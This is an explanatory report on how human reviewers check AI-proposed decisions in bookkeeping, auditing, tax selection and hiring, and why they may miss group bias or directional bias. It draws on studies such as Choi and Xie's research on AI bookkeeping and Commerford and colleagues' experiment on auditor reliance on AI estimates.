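# Human review of automated accounting and hiring decisions, and why it can miss bias

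## How people supervise automated accounting and hiring decisions

In human review of automated decisions, software proposes a decision and a person, called a human reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Changing or rejecting the proposal is called an override. Companies use human review in bookkeeping, lending and recruitment, and tax authorities use it to choose whom to audit. Employers, regulators and the public expect reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, including any bias against people of a particular sex, race or nationality.

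How much a reviewer decides depends on how much of the decision the organisation has handed to AI. *Artificial intelligence based decision-making in accounting and auditing* (Lehner, Ittonen and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-step scale from earlier research. Assisted AI supports a person who takes the action. Augmented AI handles part of the decision. Autonomous AI, which the paper places further in the future, chooses its own data and carries out its own decisions. Human review belongs to the assisted and augmented steps, because an autonomous system acts without prior approval.

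### Four kinds of review

Coding a transaction means assigning it to an account in the ledger. If a firm pays €900 to an electronics shop, for example, someone has to decide whether the purchase is equipment, whose cost the firm spreads over several years, or an expense of the current month. The software reads the supplier's name, the amount and the text of the invoice, and proposes an account, often with a confidence score meant to show how likely the proposal is to be right. The bookkeeper compares the proposal with the invoice, checks how the firm treated the same supplier before, and posts the entry or picks another account. Some firms may post high-confidence entries without review and send the bookkeeper only the rest, in which case the bookkeeper doesn't see errors that received a high score.

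An auditor who tests an accounting estimate has a different job. An accounting estimate is a figure that someone has to judge because it can't be counted, such as the value of a patent or the losses a bank expects on its loans. The company's management produces the figure, and the auditor identifies the assumptions behind it, such as the share of borrowers who will default, and checks the data that support them. The auditor may also build an independent estimate, perhaps with an AI system, and compare it with management's. If the two differ widely, the auditor asks management to explain the difference and may propose an adjustment. The auditor treats the automated output as evidence about management's figure and decides how much weight to give it.

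In tax administration, software scores each return on how likely the taxpayer is to have understated what they owe, or on the amount at stake, and ranks the returns by score. An official opens a high-ranking return, reads the items that raised the score, looks for an innocent explanation and decides whether to start an audit. Officials who work this way see little of the returns that the software ranked low, so they have few chances to notice which taxpayers it passes over.

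*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the technology and its legal background by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates. The survey divides hiring into sourcing (finding candidates), screening (narrowing the pool), selection (interviews and offers) and evaluation of the people hired. To draw up a shortlist, a recruiter typically receives a ranked list, opens the profiles near the top, compares them with the job's requirements and chooses whom to invite. According to Fabris and colleagues, biased decisions at an early stage leave later stages with a pool that misrepresents some groups. A recruiter who treats everyone on the list fairly can therefore still pass on bias introduced when the software compiled it.

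### How accounting scholars framed the problem

Lehner and colleagues looked for the ethical problems that arise when AI takes part in accounting decisions. They searched leading journals for the years 2015 to 2020, narrowed 2,472 articles to 138, and extracted 1,671 passages that described a relevant situation or process. They grouped these passages into five challenges: objectivity, privacy, transparency, accountability and trustworthiness.

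Bias falls under the challenge of objectivity. The authors argue that people make algorithms, which learn from past data that people have often selected. Asking whether AI can be objective is therefore less useful than asking how people can make objective algorithms and whether the data are free of bias. The challenges also affect one another. Bias is harder to find in a system that nobody can inspect, and a technical record of how the system works helps little if auditors cannot understand it.

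Lehner and colleagues used a model by the psychologist James Rest to work out where these problems do damage. The model divides ethical action into four steps: noticing a moral issue, judging what is right, wanting to do it, and carrying it through. They argue that the objectivity problem mainly affects the second and third steps, because biased information distorts judgement and motivation. For a human reviewer, the first step seems at least as important, because a loan officer who cannot see that one group is losing out will not know there is a moral issue to judge.

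Lehner and colleagues conclude that AI alone cannot make ethical accounting decisions and that people and AI have to share accountability. They also discuss a concern from earlier research about a "responsibility gap", in which accountants and taxpayers stop taking ethical responsibility for decisions once technology is involved. Their argument is normative and rests on an interpretive reading of the literature. They did not measure how often reviewers catch a biased output, and they say their aim was insight and not a universal test.

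### Group bias and directional bias

Accountants and discrimination researchers use the word "bias" for different things. A decision process has group bias if it systematically treats people differently by sex, race, nationality or similar group, and relevant differences between them do not explain the difference in treatment. For example, a wholesaler's accounting software has group bias if it sets lower credit limits for immigrant shopkeepers than for other shopkeepers with the same sales and payment records.

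Directional bias is a systematic lean in an accounting figure. For example, if a bank's model sets expected loan losses too low every year, the bank's reported profits will look too high. This can hurt investors without disadvantaging people of a particular sex or race. Ordinary errors differ from both directional bias and discrimination because they don't consistently lean one way. For example, a program might sometimes file travel costs under training and just as often file training costs under travel.

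An experiment showing that auditors detect over-optimistic valuations does not show whether loan officers detect unequal treatment of women. An auditor can check for directional bias by comparing an estimate with later events, such as which loans went bad. To detect group bias, a reviewer must compare how different people were treated, but may have neither the other people's files nor a record of which group each person belongs to.

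Software can acquire group bias without anyone intending it. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and found in 2015 that it did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, as Recruiter reported in *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). The company edited the tool to treat women-related terms as neutral, but dropped it by early 2017. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says the company did so because it could not rule out the tool learning other ways to discriminate.

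### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. For example, a bookkeeper might post a proposed entry even though the invoice in front of them contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice from a machine when one would follow the same advice from a colleague. An auditor might set aside a sound valuation because software produced it.

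Acceptance rates alone do not reveal automation bias or algorithm aversion. A reviewer who accepts 98 proposals out of 100 may be careless, or the system may have been right 98 times. A reviewer who rejects half may dislike machines or may have a poor system to work with. To detect automation bias, researchers can plant known errors, count how many reviewers let through, and compare that number with the errors made by people who did the same task without a proposal. To detect algorithm aversion, they can give all reviewers the same advice but tell half of them that it came from a human expert.

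More overrides mean less bias only if reviewers use them to correct biased decisions. Reviewers who show automation bias pass on whatever group bias the system has, while those who show algorithm aversion replace its judgement with their own, which may be better or worse. Fabris and colleagues note that recruiters' assessments of "cultural fit" can help keep a workforce uniform. A recruiter who accepts nearly everything the system proposes still adds group bias if the few overrides all favour people who resemble the current staff.

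### Why a reviewer may not see group bias

Reviewers usually see cases one at a time, and a rejected application contains something that could serve as a reason for rejection. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), a set of psychological studies, starts from the premise that evidence for or against discrimination in a specific case is often ambiguous. Group bias is a pattern across many decisions, and a reviewer may never see enough of them to detect it.

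Suppose a system approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. These percentages are selection rates, the share of a group's members who receive a given outcome, such as a loan, an interview or a tax audit. The selection-rate ratio is group B's rate divided by group A's, or 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

A reviewer who sees 20 files from each group should expect 12 approvals in group A and 9 in group B. The standard error, which measures how far the gap between two samples typically strays through chance, is

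√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.156.

The gap of 0.15 is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. A system that approved both groups at the same rate of 52.5% would still produce a difference of three or more approvals, in either direction, about four times in ten. The unequal system would approve at least as many people from group B as from group A in about one such batch in five, so even a reviewer who kept a careful tally could be wrongly reassured.

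With 400 files from each group and the same approval rates, the expected approvals are 240 and 180. The standard error falls to about 0.035, so the gap between the rates is now more than four standard errors wide, which would almost never happen by chance. Reaching the usual threshold of two standard errors would take about 87 files from each group, and even then the observed gap would fall short about half the time.

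American employers have had a simpler test since 1978, when four federal bodies adopted joint guidelines on how employers choose staff. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). The system in the example has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the 80% threshold.

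A difference too small to break the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. When the numbers are too small, the guidelines allow agencies to consider results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. These exceptions matter because the rule can give the wrong result. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an older statistical study, found that the rule misses many cases of discrimination and wrongly flags a substantial fraction of fair practices. In the running example, with 20 files from each group, a fair system would break the rule roughly four times in ten. With 400 from each, a system whose true ratio is 0.75 would still show a ratio of 0.8 or better about one time in six.

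The four-fifths rule's legal standing is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. It accepted that statistics can still be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC's proposal to withdraw them went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Whatever happens to the guidelines, four-fifths can still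 be used as a rule of thumb for describing a gap.

Seeing many cases does little to help reviewers detect bias if they see only one outcome, as when a recruiter studies only the shortlist. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judging whether a decision-maker discriminated overlook information they could infer but do not have in front of them, and expect equal numbers in whatever group they are looking at. Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 20 men and 10 women. The hiring rate is 20% for both, but the list of people hired has twice as many men, which looks like bias in favor of men, and the list of people rejected also has twice as many men, which looks like bias against them. The effect appeared in American, Asian and European samples, whether or not the decision-maker was actually discriminating.

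The file may not show group membership. The US tax agency selects returns for audit without using race, and an employer can hide names and photos from recruiters, as in a Danish study. Masking makes it harder for reviewers to discriminate directly, but also harder for them to notice discrimination by the software, because they cannot sort the decisions by group and compare the rates, no matter how many files they see.

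Someone else in the organisation can hold the missing data and run the comparison. Under the EEOC guidelines, employers should keep records that show the effect of their selection procedures by sex and by race or ethnic group, and large employers may use a sample. American employers may soon have less reason to collect such data. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the requirement to file the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other organisations break down their workforce by race and sex.

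Software that isn't given a protected characteristic can still be biased through proxies, which are other inputs correlated with that characteristic. Fabris and colleagues give examples from hiring: names and spoken languages in a CV can correlate strongly with some migration backgrounds, and voice and appearance in a video interview can indicate gender. Lehner and colleagues discuss the proposal that lending software should ignore race, gender and sexual orientation. Software that ignores them can still reproduce much of the old pattern of bias from the remaining information.

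Proxies are hard for a reviewer to challenge because many of them are also legitimate inputs. For example, a recruiter has a sensible reason to consider the distance between an applicant's home and the workplace, because a reliable commute can influence job satisfaction. But as Fabris and colleagues point out, past discrimination has shaped where people live and where public transport runs. Commuting distance can therefore work against some racial and ethnic groups. A reviewer who sees a long commute and a lower score in the file can't tell from it how much of the lower score reflects the commute's relevance to the job.

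Checking a hiring system's predictions against results may not reveal bias. Employers often train hiring software on how long past employees stayed or how their managers rated them. If managers underrated women or Black employees, a system that predicts the ratings accurately will reproduce their bias, and a reviewer who compares its predictions with the personnel records will find that they agree.

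### Correction compared with what?

Whether review has helped depends on what it is compared with. Reviewed decisions can be compared with those that would have resulted from accepting every proposal the system made, which shows what the reviewer added. They can also be compared with the decisions similar people would have made on the same cases without the system, which shows what the organisation gained or lost by introducing the software and keeping a person to check it.

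The two can lead to opposite conclusions. In the invented figures below, groups A and B are equally qualified. Each cell gives A's approval rate, B's approval rate and their ratio.

| Employer | System alone | People alone | Reviewed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60%, 45% (0.75) | 60%, 57% (0.95) | 60%, 51% (0.85) |
| Second | 60%, 57% (0.95) | 60%, 45% (0.75) | 60%, 51% (0.85) |

At the first employer, the reviewers corrected part of the system's bias, raising the ratio from 0.75 to 0.85. But applicants from group B did better before the employer bought the system, when recruiters working alone approved 57% of them. At the second employer, the reviewers made the results of a nearly even-handed system more biased, but group B still does better than it did when people decided alone. The outcome after review is the same at both employers. An employer needs to compare that outcome with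 the system's alone to decide whether to keep its reviewers, and with that of people alone to decide whether to keep the software.

Comparing reviewed decisions with the system's proposals is usually easier than comparing them with decisions people make unaided, because an organisation can record each proposal before review. The comparison with unaided decisions requires people to judge the same files without seeing any proposal, ideally with reviewers assigned at random to work with or without the system's help. Decisions made before the software arrived are a weaker substitute, because the applicants and jobs may have changed since then.

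Hiring decisions that people make without an algorithm can also be biased. Fabris and colleagues cite field experiments in which employers were less likely to contact Black applicants than otherwise identical white ones. They also conclude that nobody yet knows whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than low-tech alternatives, or which kinds can. An organisation that knows only its ratio after human review, which is 0.85 in both rows of the table, therefore cannot tell whether it resembles the first employer or the second.

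The ratio can also improve in ways that few people would call a correction. Reviewers who leave group B's approval rate at 45% and cut group A's from 60% to 53% raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.85, as the reviewers at the first employer did, but nobody in group B gains an approval. And if the groups differ in relevant ways, an unequal ratio doesn't prove group bias. The ratio means little without the approval rates and the qualifications of the people in each group.

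## AI bookkeeping and the accountants who check it

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford University and Chloe Xie of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied accountants who use AI for routine bookkeeping. They released *Human + AI in Accounting* as a working paper in 2025, and the *Journal of Accounting Research* published it in 2026. The study covers productivity, the quality of accounts and ordinary errors, but does not measure group bias. In the project's public register entry, Choi and Xie (2025) listed outcomes such as the timeliness of the accounts, the number of clients, working hours and job satisfaction, none of which compares groups of people.

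### The software and the study

Choi and Xie worked with a San Francisco company that sells accounting software. According to Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting*, the software combines bookkeeping systems with large language models, which are AI systems trained to process and produce text. For each transaction in receipts, invoices or bank statements, it proposes a ledger category with a confidence score, and the accountant accepts or changes the category. According to Choi and Xie's project description, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, the software also reconciles accounts, which means matching the ledger against other records such as bank statements, and records accruals, which are income or costs that belong to a month in which no cash has moved.

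Other vendors' systems work similarly. CPA.com's *2025 AI in Accounting Report* (2025) describes systems that flag transactions based on confidence thresholds, so that accountants act as "reviewers, not doers".

Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants, analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, and ran a pilot experiment. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, so they describe an early generation of these tools. Nine of the accountants worked for the partner company and almost all the others used its software, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the working paper at length. The sample therefore doesn't represent the whole profession. Even in this group, AI use was uneven. About 10% used it in their daily routines and another 10% had never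 tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

### What AI users did differently

PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and logged 21% more billable hours than those who didn't. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their working time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week. Some summaries misreport this as an 8.5% cut in the time spent on routine work, which would save only 51 minutes for someone who spends ten hours a week on data entry. AI users spent more time on client communication and quality assurance, so some of the time saved may have gone into checking.

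AI users also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Accountants in the sample took about 21.6 days on average to close a month, so this reduction would bring the total to 14.1 days, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics.

The firms' ledgers became 12% more detailed, measured by the number of accounts they used to categorise transactions. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, gives the example of a broad payroll category that AI helped to split into bonuses, benefits and meals. More detail makes a ledger more informative if the entries are right, but the measure does not reflect whether they are. Software that scattered travel costs over three unsuitable accounts would also raise it.

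Choi and Xie did not decide who used AI in the field, which makes it hard to say what AI caused. Suppose accountants with 31 clients each get the software because they are busy, while accountants with 20 clients don't. The users will support 55% more clients than the others even if the software does nothing. Well-organised firms may likewise close their books early and adopt new tools early, without one causing the other.

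Choi and Xie (2024) knew about this problem. When they first registered the project behind *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, they planned a randomised controlled trial. By April 2025 the register entry described an analysis of field data from the partner company instead, plus an experiment to deal with part of the selection problem. They also planned to use differences in when firms got the software. Comparing the same firm before and after adoption removes the effect of lasting differences such as size, but not the effect of other changes that happen at the same time, such as hiring staff.

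In the pilot experiment, Choi and Xie randomly assigned some participants to work with AI, and these participants categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. Random assignment rules out self-selection as an explanation, so this result is the best evidence in the study that the software helps people categorise transactions. It doesn't confirm the 55% or the 7.5 days, which come from comparing users with non-users outside the experiment. It is also stronger evidence for the value of adding the software than for the value of the reviewer, because people can be more accurate with AI than without it and still miss most of its mistakes. Choi and Xie also used the pilot to examine the effects of AI errors, but they describe that analysis as preliminary.

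### Who steps in when confidence is low

Experienced accountants intervened more often when the software's confidence was low. Choi and Xie wrote, in a passage quoted by CFO Dive, that less experienced accountants "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low", which would be automation bias, or may make too little use of its suggestions. Murray reports more firmly that junior staff are more likely to take the software's output at face value, even when it comes with a warning.

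Experience also affected which tasks accountants gave to AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the accountants' experience varied) went with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals. Accountants can often check a category against an invoice, but an accrual can require estimating a bill that hasn't arrived, so there may be no document that would expose a mistake.

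Accountants tended to follow the AI's category even for uncertain transactions. MIT Sloan reports that Choi and Xie see this as a concern because it could let the AI's errors into the accounts. Of the accountants surveyed, 62% were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated reporting.

Accepting an uncertain proposal can be reasonable. Suppose the software gives an expense a 45% chance of being office supplies, 30% equipment and 25% repairs. An accountant with no other information should choose office supplies, although that choice will be wrong more often than right. Accepting the proposal becomes automation bias if the invoice would settle the question and the accountant doesn't read it.

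Choi and Xie favour the explanation that experienced accountants change more low-confidence proposals because they are better at interpreting the scores. This is plausible, but the field data can't easily separate it from differences in the work. If firms give their most difficult clients to senior staff, those staff will change more low-confidence proposals even if they are no more alert than their junior colleagues.

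### How a confident system can be wrong in one direction

All of this concerns proposals with low scores. A system can also be wrong when its score is high, in which case even an experienced accountant who watches the scores carefully gets no warning.

A system is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so nine in ten of the proposals it scores at 90% should be correct. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a Northeastern University post on invoice coding whose author works with the software company PredictAP, points out that good calibration across all predictions doesn't guarantee that any individual score is accurate. The nine in ten refers to "comparable" cases, and invoices differ in so many ways that it isn't clear which ones are comparable.

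Suppose a chain of laundries has 1,000 transactions a month, and its software proposes a category for each one with a confidence score of 95%. The software gets 950 right. The other 50 are washing machine repairs at €400 each, and it files them all as new equipment. The scores are perfectly calibrated over the whole month, even though the software gets every repair wrong.

The laundry should count a repair as an expense in the month it happens, but it spreads the cost of equipment over 60 months. Each month, €20,000 of repairs therefore goes missing from its expenses and comes back in instalments of about €333. Over a year, starting with the month of each repair, these instalments add up to

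(€20,000 / 60) × (12 + 11 + … + 1) = €26,000.

The laundry should have recorded €240,000 of repair costs, so its profit before tax is €214,000 too high. This directional bias comes from software that is right 95% of the time and reports its accuracy correctly.

Now suppose that the 50 errors were 25 repairs filed as equipment and 25 equipment purchases filed as repairs, again at €400 each. Their effects on profit would cancel out. The software's confidence scores and number of errors would be the same as before, so the scores can't show whether the errors cancel out or all lean the same way and inflate profit by €214,000.

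If the laundry sends only entries with scores below 90% to its bookkeeper, the bookkeeper will never see the misfiled repairs. Random checks of the other entries would help, but small samples can easily miss the pattern. A random 20 of the 1,000 entries will contain one misfiled repair on average. In nearly three months out of four, the bookkeeper will find one or none, and a single misfiled invoice looks like an ordinary mistake. Sorting the entries by supplier would work much better, because the bookkeeper would see that every bill from the repair company was filed under equipment.

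The software may well have learned the error from the laundry's own records. Jeff Seibert, founder of the accounting software company Digits, told Accounting Today's *Humans* that AI bookkeeping can look correct and still be "biased by what has been previously done in their books". In the same article, Gina Montgomery of the accounting firm Armanino warns that AI could take a misclassification that a person might make in one month and repeat it thousands of times. If the laundry's bookkeepers had always filed repairs as equipment, testing the software against their old entries or comparing the accounts with last year's would not reveal the mistake.

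A Northeastern University post discusses explaining a proposal by showing reviewers how the firm coded similar invoices in the past. That could make things worse here, because the bookkeeper would see last month's repair bill filed under equipment and conclude that the proposal was right. The post also suggests showing counterexamples, meaning similar invoices that the firm coded differently. A repair bill filed under repairs would make the bookkeeper think about which treatment is correct. But the post describes finding useful counterexamples as an open research problem, and if the laundry has never filed a repair correctly, no such example exists.

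Reviewers' decisions also affect the software's later proposals. PredictAP retrains its models every day on customers' corrections, so a bookkeeper who keeps moving repairs to the right account may stop the software from misclassifying them. If the bookkeeper accepts the wrong proposals, the models get no correction to learn from. A system that learns too quickly can also pick up a reviewer's mistake.

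### Reviewing text and professional judgement

Accountants also use AI to write and summarise documents, and this output may come without a confidence score or a short list of possible answers. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS, 2026) commissioned a year-long study of generative AI and professional judgement. Researchers from Alliance Manchester Business School and Aston Business School studied Beever and Struthers, a mid-tier British accounting firm that is now part of Menzies. They surveyed more than 200 accounting professionals, held 50 interviews and wrote four case studies.

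Most respondents used AI for fairly simple work: 53% for writing emails and editing text, 46% for summarising meetings or documents, and about a third for help with spreadsheets and other software. Although 74% said it sped up their tasks, only 22% said this had substantially increased their overall work rate. These gains seem more modest than Choi and Xie's finding of 55% more clients a week. The tools and tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to expect Choi and Xie's figures to hold for every accountant who starts using AI.

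In the ICAS survey, 72% of respondents feared that AI could produce errors or incorrect decisions. The researchers also warned that hidden cognitive biases could skew accountants' judgement, and called for safeguards against relying too much on AI. The survey figures record opinions at one firm and don't measure group bias or how many errors the accountants caught.

AI-generated summaries are especially hard to review. The University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* describes its team's early findings, which include the risk that these summaries lose crucial context. A bookkeeper can check a proposed category against the invoice. But a reviewer who reads only a summary of a 60-page contract can't tell that the summary omits a penalty clause, and reading the whole contract to check takes up much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

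Large firms have published documents with AI errors in them. Abdul Ghani, a finance manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, described four cases in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA in August 2026:

- Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government in October 2025 for a report with invented citations.
- Deloitte Canada had a similar incident a month later. Deloitte acknowledged the errors in both reports and submitted corrected versions.
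- EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026. One investigation found that AI had invented up to 60% of its references.
- KPMG International published a report on AI whose case studies turned out to be inaccurate, according to an investigation by GPTZero in June 2026.

The EY report also contradicted itself. Its summary put the global market for loyalty points at more than $200 billion, of which 30% to 50% was unused. Later pages gave more than $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. A reader could have found this mistake by comparing the two passages, whereas finding an invented citation requires looking up the work.

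Ghani thinks the firms almost certainly reviewed these documents before publishing them, but too superficially. He blames automation bias, which he infers from the fact that the errors reached readers. They could also have done so because a reviewer ran out of time or was never asked to check the references. There is some evidence that many organisations check little of what AI produces. In a McKinsey survey cited by Accounting Today, only 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said that employees review all of its output before use. A similar share said that employees check 20% of it or less.

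Human review sometimes catches expensive mistakes. Montgomery recalled a medical organisation whose AI system confused 20 boxes with 20 cases when ordering gloves, an error that someone noticed during a manual check. Stories like this and the four published reports show that reviewers catch some errors and miss others, but they don't show how often, because nobody counted the errors that reviewers fixed without reporting or the ones that nobody has found.

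### A protocol that accountants have not yet tried

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a four-step protocol for better review. The accountant first records an independent estimate, before seeing the AI's output. The system then shows its output with links to the sources. Next, the accountant checks the evidence and the reasoning. Finally, they write a conclusion explaining which advice they accepted and which they rejected.

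The AI's role depends on the task. If a bank has already approved the assumptions behind its expected loan losses, the AI can lead the calculation, because a person can check the result by recomputing it. A person should lead when the task requires choosing between defensible assumptions, such as two economic forecasts. These allocations are untested hypotheses.

Huang and colleagues have not tested the protocol with accountants either. Their main exercise examined whether two people could apply the categories consistently to 20 invented cases. The two agreed on the stage of work in all 20 cases. They also agreed in 18 on whether the task mainly involved handling information or making a judgement, but this includes cases that both called mixed or unclear. They chose the same one of the two main answers in only 12 cases. Huang and colleagues also tested a method for finding the source of 18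 figures in three banks' annual reports. The search ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18, with or without an extra check that the value, period and unit appeared together. They state that their findings do not establish an improvement in professional judgement.

The idea behind the protocol is still reasonable. A bookkeeper at the laundry who had to code a repair bill before seeing the software's proposal would probably write "repairs" and then have to explain the disagreement. But according to the paper, an accountant's first estimate can itself be wrong and hard to let go of, and compulsory checks can become a formality. In accounting experiments, people have also discounted advice because it came from AI, so an extra checkpoint might lead some accountants to reject good proposals.

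Time is another obstacle in bookkeeping, because an accountant who codes every transaction independently uses up the hours that the software saved. The laundry could instead use the protocol on a random 100 of its 1,000 monthly entries. That sample would contain about five misfiled repairs on average, which should be enough to make the bookkeeper look up the rest.

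## Auditors who discount an AI system's estimate

A bookkeeper can check a doubtful entry against the invoice, but an auditor testing an accounting estimate, such as a bank's expected loan losses, has no such document because nobody yet knows which borrowers will default. The auditor has to weigh management's figure against an independent one, and in several experiments auditors gave the independent figure less weight when it came from AI. These experiments concern directional bias and did not measure group bias.

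### How a small adjustment leaves bias in the accounts

Suppose a bank's managers expect to lose €100 million on its loans and set that amount aside as an allowance for loan losses, which lowers the bank's profit. The auditor asks a valuation specialist, either an employee of the audit firm or an outside expert, for an independent estimate. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, has separate rules for specialists who work for the company under audit, according to its *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025).

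The specialist arrives at €130 million, so management's figure may be €30 million too low, and the auditor has to decide how large an adjustment to propose.

If the specialist is right, an adjustment of €30 million removes the bias. An adjustment of €20 million leaves the bank's profit €10 million too high, and one of €10 million leaves it €20 million too high. Splitting the difference leaves half the bias in the accounts, even though it may seem fair to both sides. Managers often prefer to report higher profits, so the bias that auditors leave uncorrected will tend to overstate profits across companies.

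The specialist can be wrong too, so a larger adjustment isn't always better. Researchers therefore test for algorithm aversion by giving all auditors the same evidence and varying only its stated source.

### The loan-loss experiment

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment of this kind in *Man Versus Machine*. The details below come from an earlier working paper on the experiment, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. The 170 participants were senior associates at Big Four audit firms, with about four years' experience on average. Only 4% had worked with an AI system on an audit.

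Each participant played the auditor in charge of a fictional client, Heartland National Bank. The audit firm's estimate implied that Heartland's allowance was too low and its earnings $28 million too high. The firm and the bank disagreed about the value of the collateral, the property a bank can sell if a borrower defaults. Small differences in that value can greatly change the bank's loss. When a borrower defaults on a $10 million debt, the bank loses $2 million if the collateral sells for $8 million, but only $1 million if it sells for $9 million.

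Property prices had risen since the last appraisals, so both sides raised the old values, but Heartland raised them more. Its managers said they were confident in their method and preferred to make no adjustment.

The researchers varied two things, one of which was the stated source of the firm's estimate. Some participants read that it came from the firm's valuation specialists, and others that it came from its AI system, Amadeus. The reports were identical, and both groups were told that the source was reasonably accurate and an approved source of audit evidence.

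The second difference was how Heartland updated the collateral values. In one version, it applied detailed market data from two property price indices in the same way to all its loans. In the other, loan officers and credit analysts relied on brokers' opinions or their own research. The published paper describes this as a contrast between relatively objective and subjective inputs, while the working paper calls it a difference in structure.

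Objective inputs can still produce a biased estimate. The audit firm had examined three price indices, and Heartland had used only the two most aggressive. For example, if three indices show growth of 6%, 9% and 12%, all three average 9%, but the top two average 10.5%. An auditor who checks only whether the bank copied the indices correctly will find no mistake.

The table shows the average adjustment in each version and how much of the $28 million it would leave uncorrected.

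| How Heartland updated its values | Source of the firm's estimate | Average adjustment | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market data | Human specialists | $19.81m | $8.19m |
| Market data | AI system | $11.20m | $16.80m |
| Staff judgement | Human specialists | $22.13m | $5.87m |
| Staff judgement | AI system | $19.94m | $8.06m |

Commerford and colleagues concluded that auditors propose smaller adjustments when contradictory evidence comes from AI, particularly when management uses relatively objective inputs. When Heartland used market data, auditors proposed correcting 71% of the $28 million gap if the firm's estimate came from human specialists, but only 40% if it came from the AI system. If the estimate was right, auditors using the AI system did worse than those working with human specialists, and worse than if they had accepted the system's figure, which would have corrected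 the whole gap. When Heartland relied on staff judgement, the source changed the proposed adjustment by only $2.19 million, a difference that could easily be chance.

The auditors' questionnaire answers suggest how this happened. Auditors thought more highly of management's evidence when it rested on market data, whether their own firm's estimate came from people or from AI. But that opinion led to smaller adjustments only when the firm's estimate came from AI. Auditors were also more concerned about the AI system's expertise and thought its evidence less likely to convince management. The results held when the researchers controlled for these views.

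When Heartland used market data, the AI label had a large and statistically strong effect. There is weaker evidence that the label mattered more with market data than with staff judgement. That difference was statistically significant after the researchers excluded 29 people who had misidentified the source of the estimate or Heartland's method, but not when all 199 responses were included. The exclusions were also uneven, removing 12 of the 47 people who had the AI system and market data but only 3 of the 50 who had human specialists and staff judgement. Uneven exclusions can distort a randomised comparison, because the people left in one group may be more attentive than those in the other.

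Human specialists aren't a neutral standard either. *Does Status Equal Substance?* (2024) reports that when a specialist disagrees with the client, auditors rely more on high-status specialists because they see these specialists as influential, and that auditors seem to know they are relying on influence more than competence. Some of the extra weight auditors gave Heartland's human specialists may therefore have had little to do with the quality of the specialists' work.

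### When auditors give AI more weight

Later experiments tested conditions that might make auditors more willing to use an AI system's estimates. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) compared a static algorithm, which uses fixed rules, with a learning algorithm, which can find new predictors and change how much weight it gives them. *The Accounting Review* later published the study.

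In the first experiment, 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience reviewed an oil and gas company's patent. The company had already written the patent down by $13.2 million, and the audit firm's system implied a further loss of $10.5 million. The company forecast faster revenue growth than the system did, and the price of natural gas was a good guide to that growth. Some auditors saw four gas price forecasts that fluctuated and diverged, while others saw four steadier forecasts with the same yearly averages.

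When the forecasts diverged, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.59 million if the system could learn and $4.97 million if it was static. When the forecasts were steady, the averages were $5.74 million for the learning system and $6.73 million for the static one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second experiment used a more direct measure. The 145 participants, recruited online, had business degrees but were not necessarily accountants. They estimated the patent's value themselves, saw the system's estimate, which was always 20% lower, and could then revise their own. Ulla and Commerford calculated the weight each person gave to the advice:

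weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − system's estimate).

Someone who starts at $10 million, sees an estimate of $8 million and settles on $8.5 million has closed $1.5 million of the $2 million gap, a weight of 0.75. Under high uncertainty, the average weight was 0.75 for the learning algorithm and 0.63 for the static one. Under low uncertainty, the averages were almost equal, at 0.62 and 0.64.

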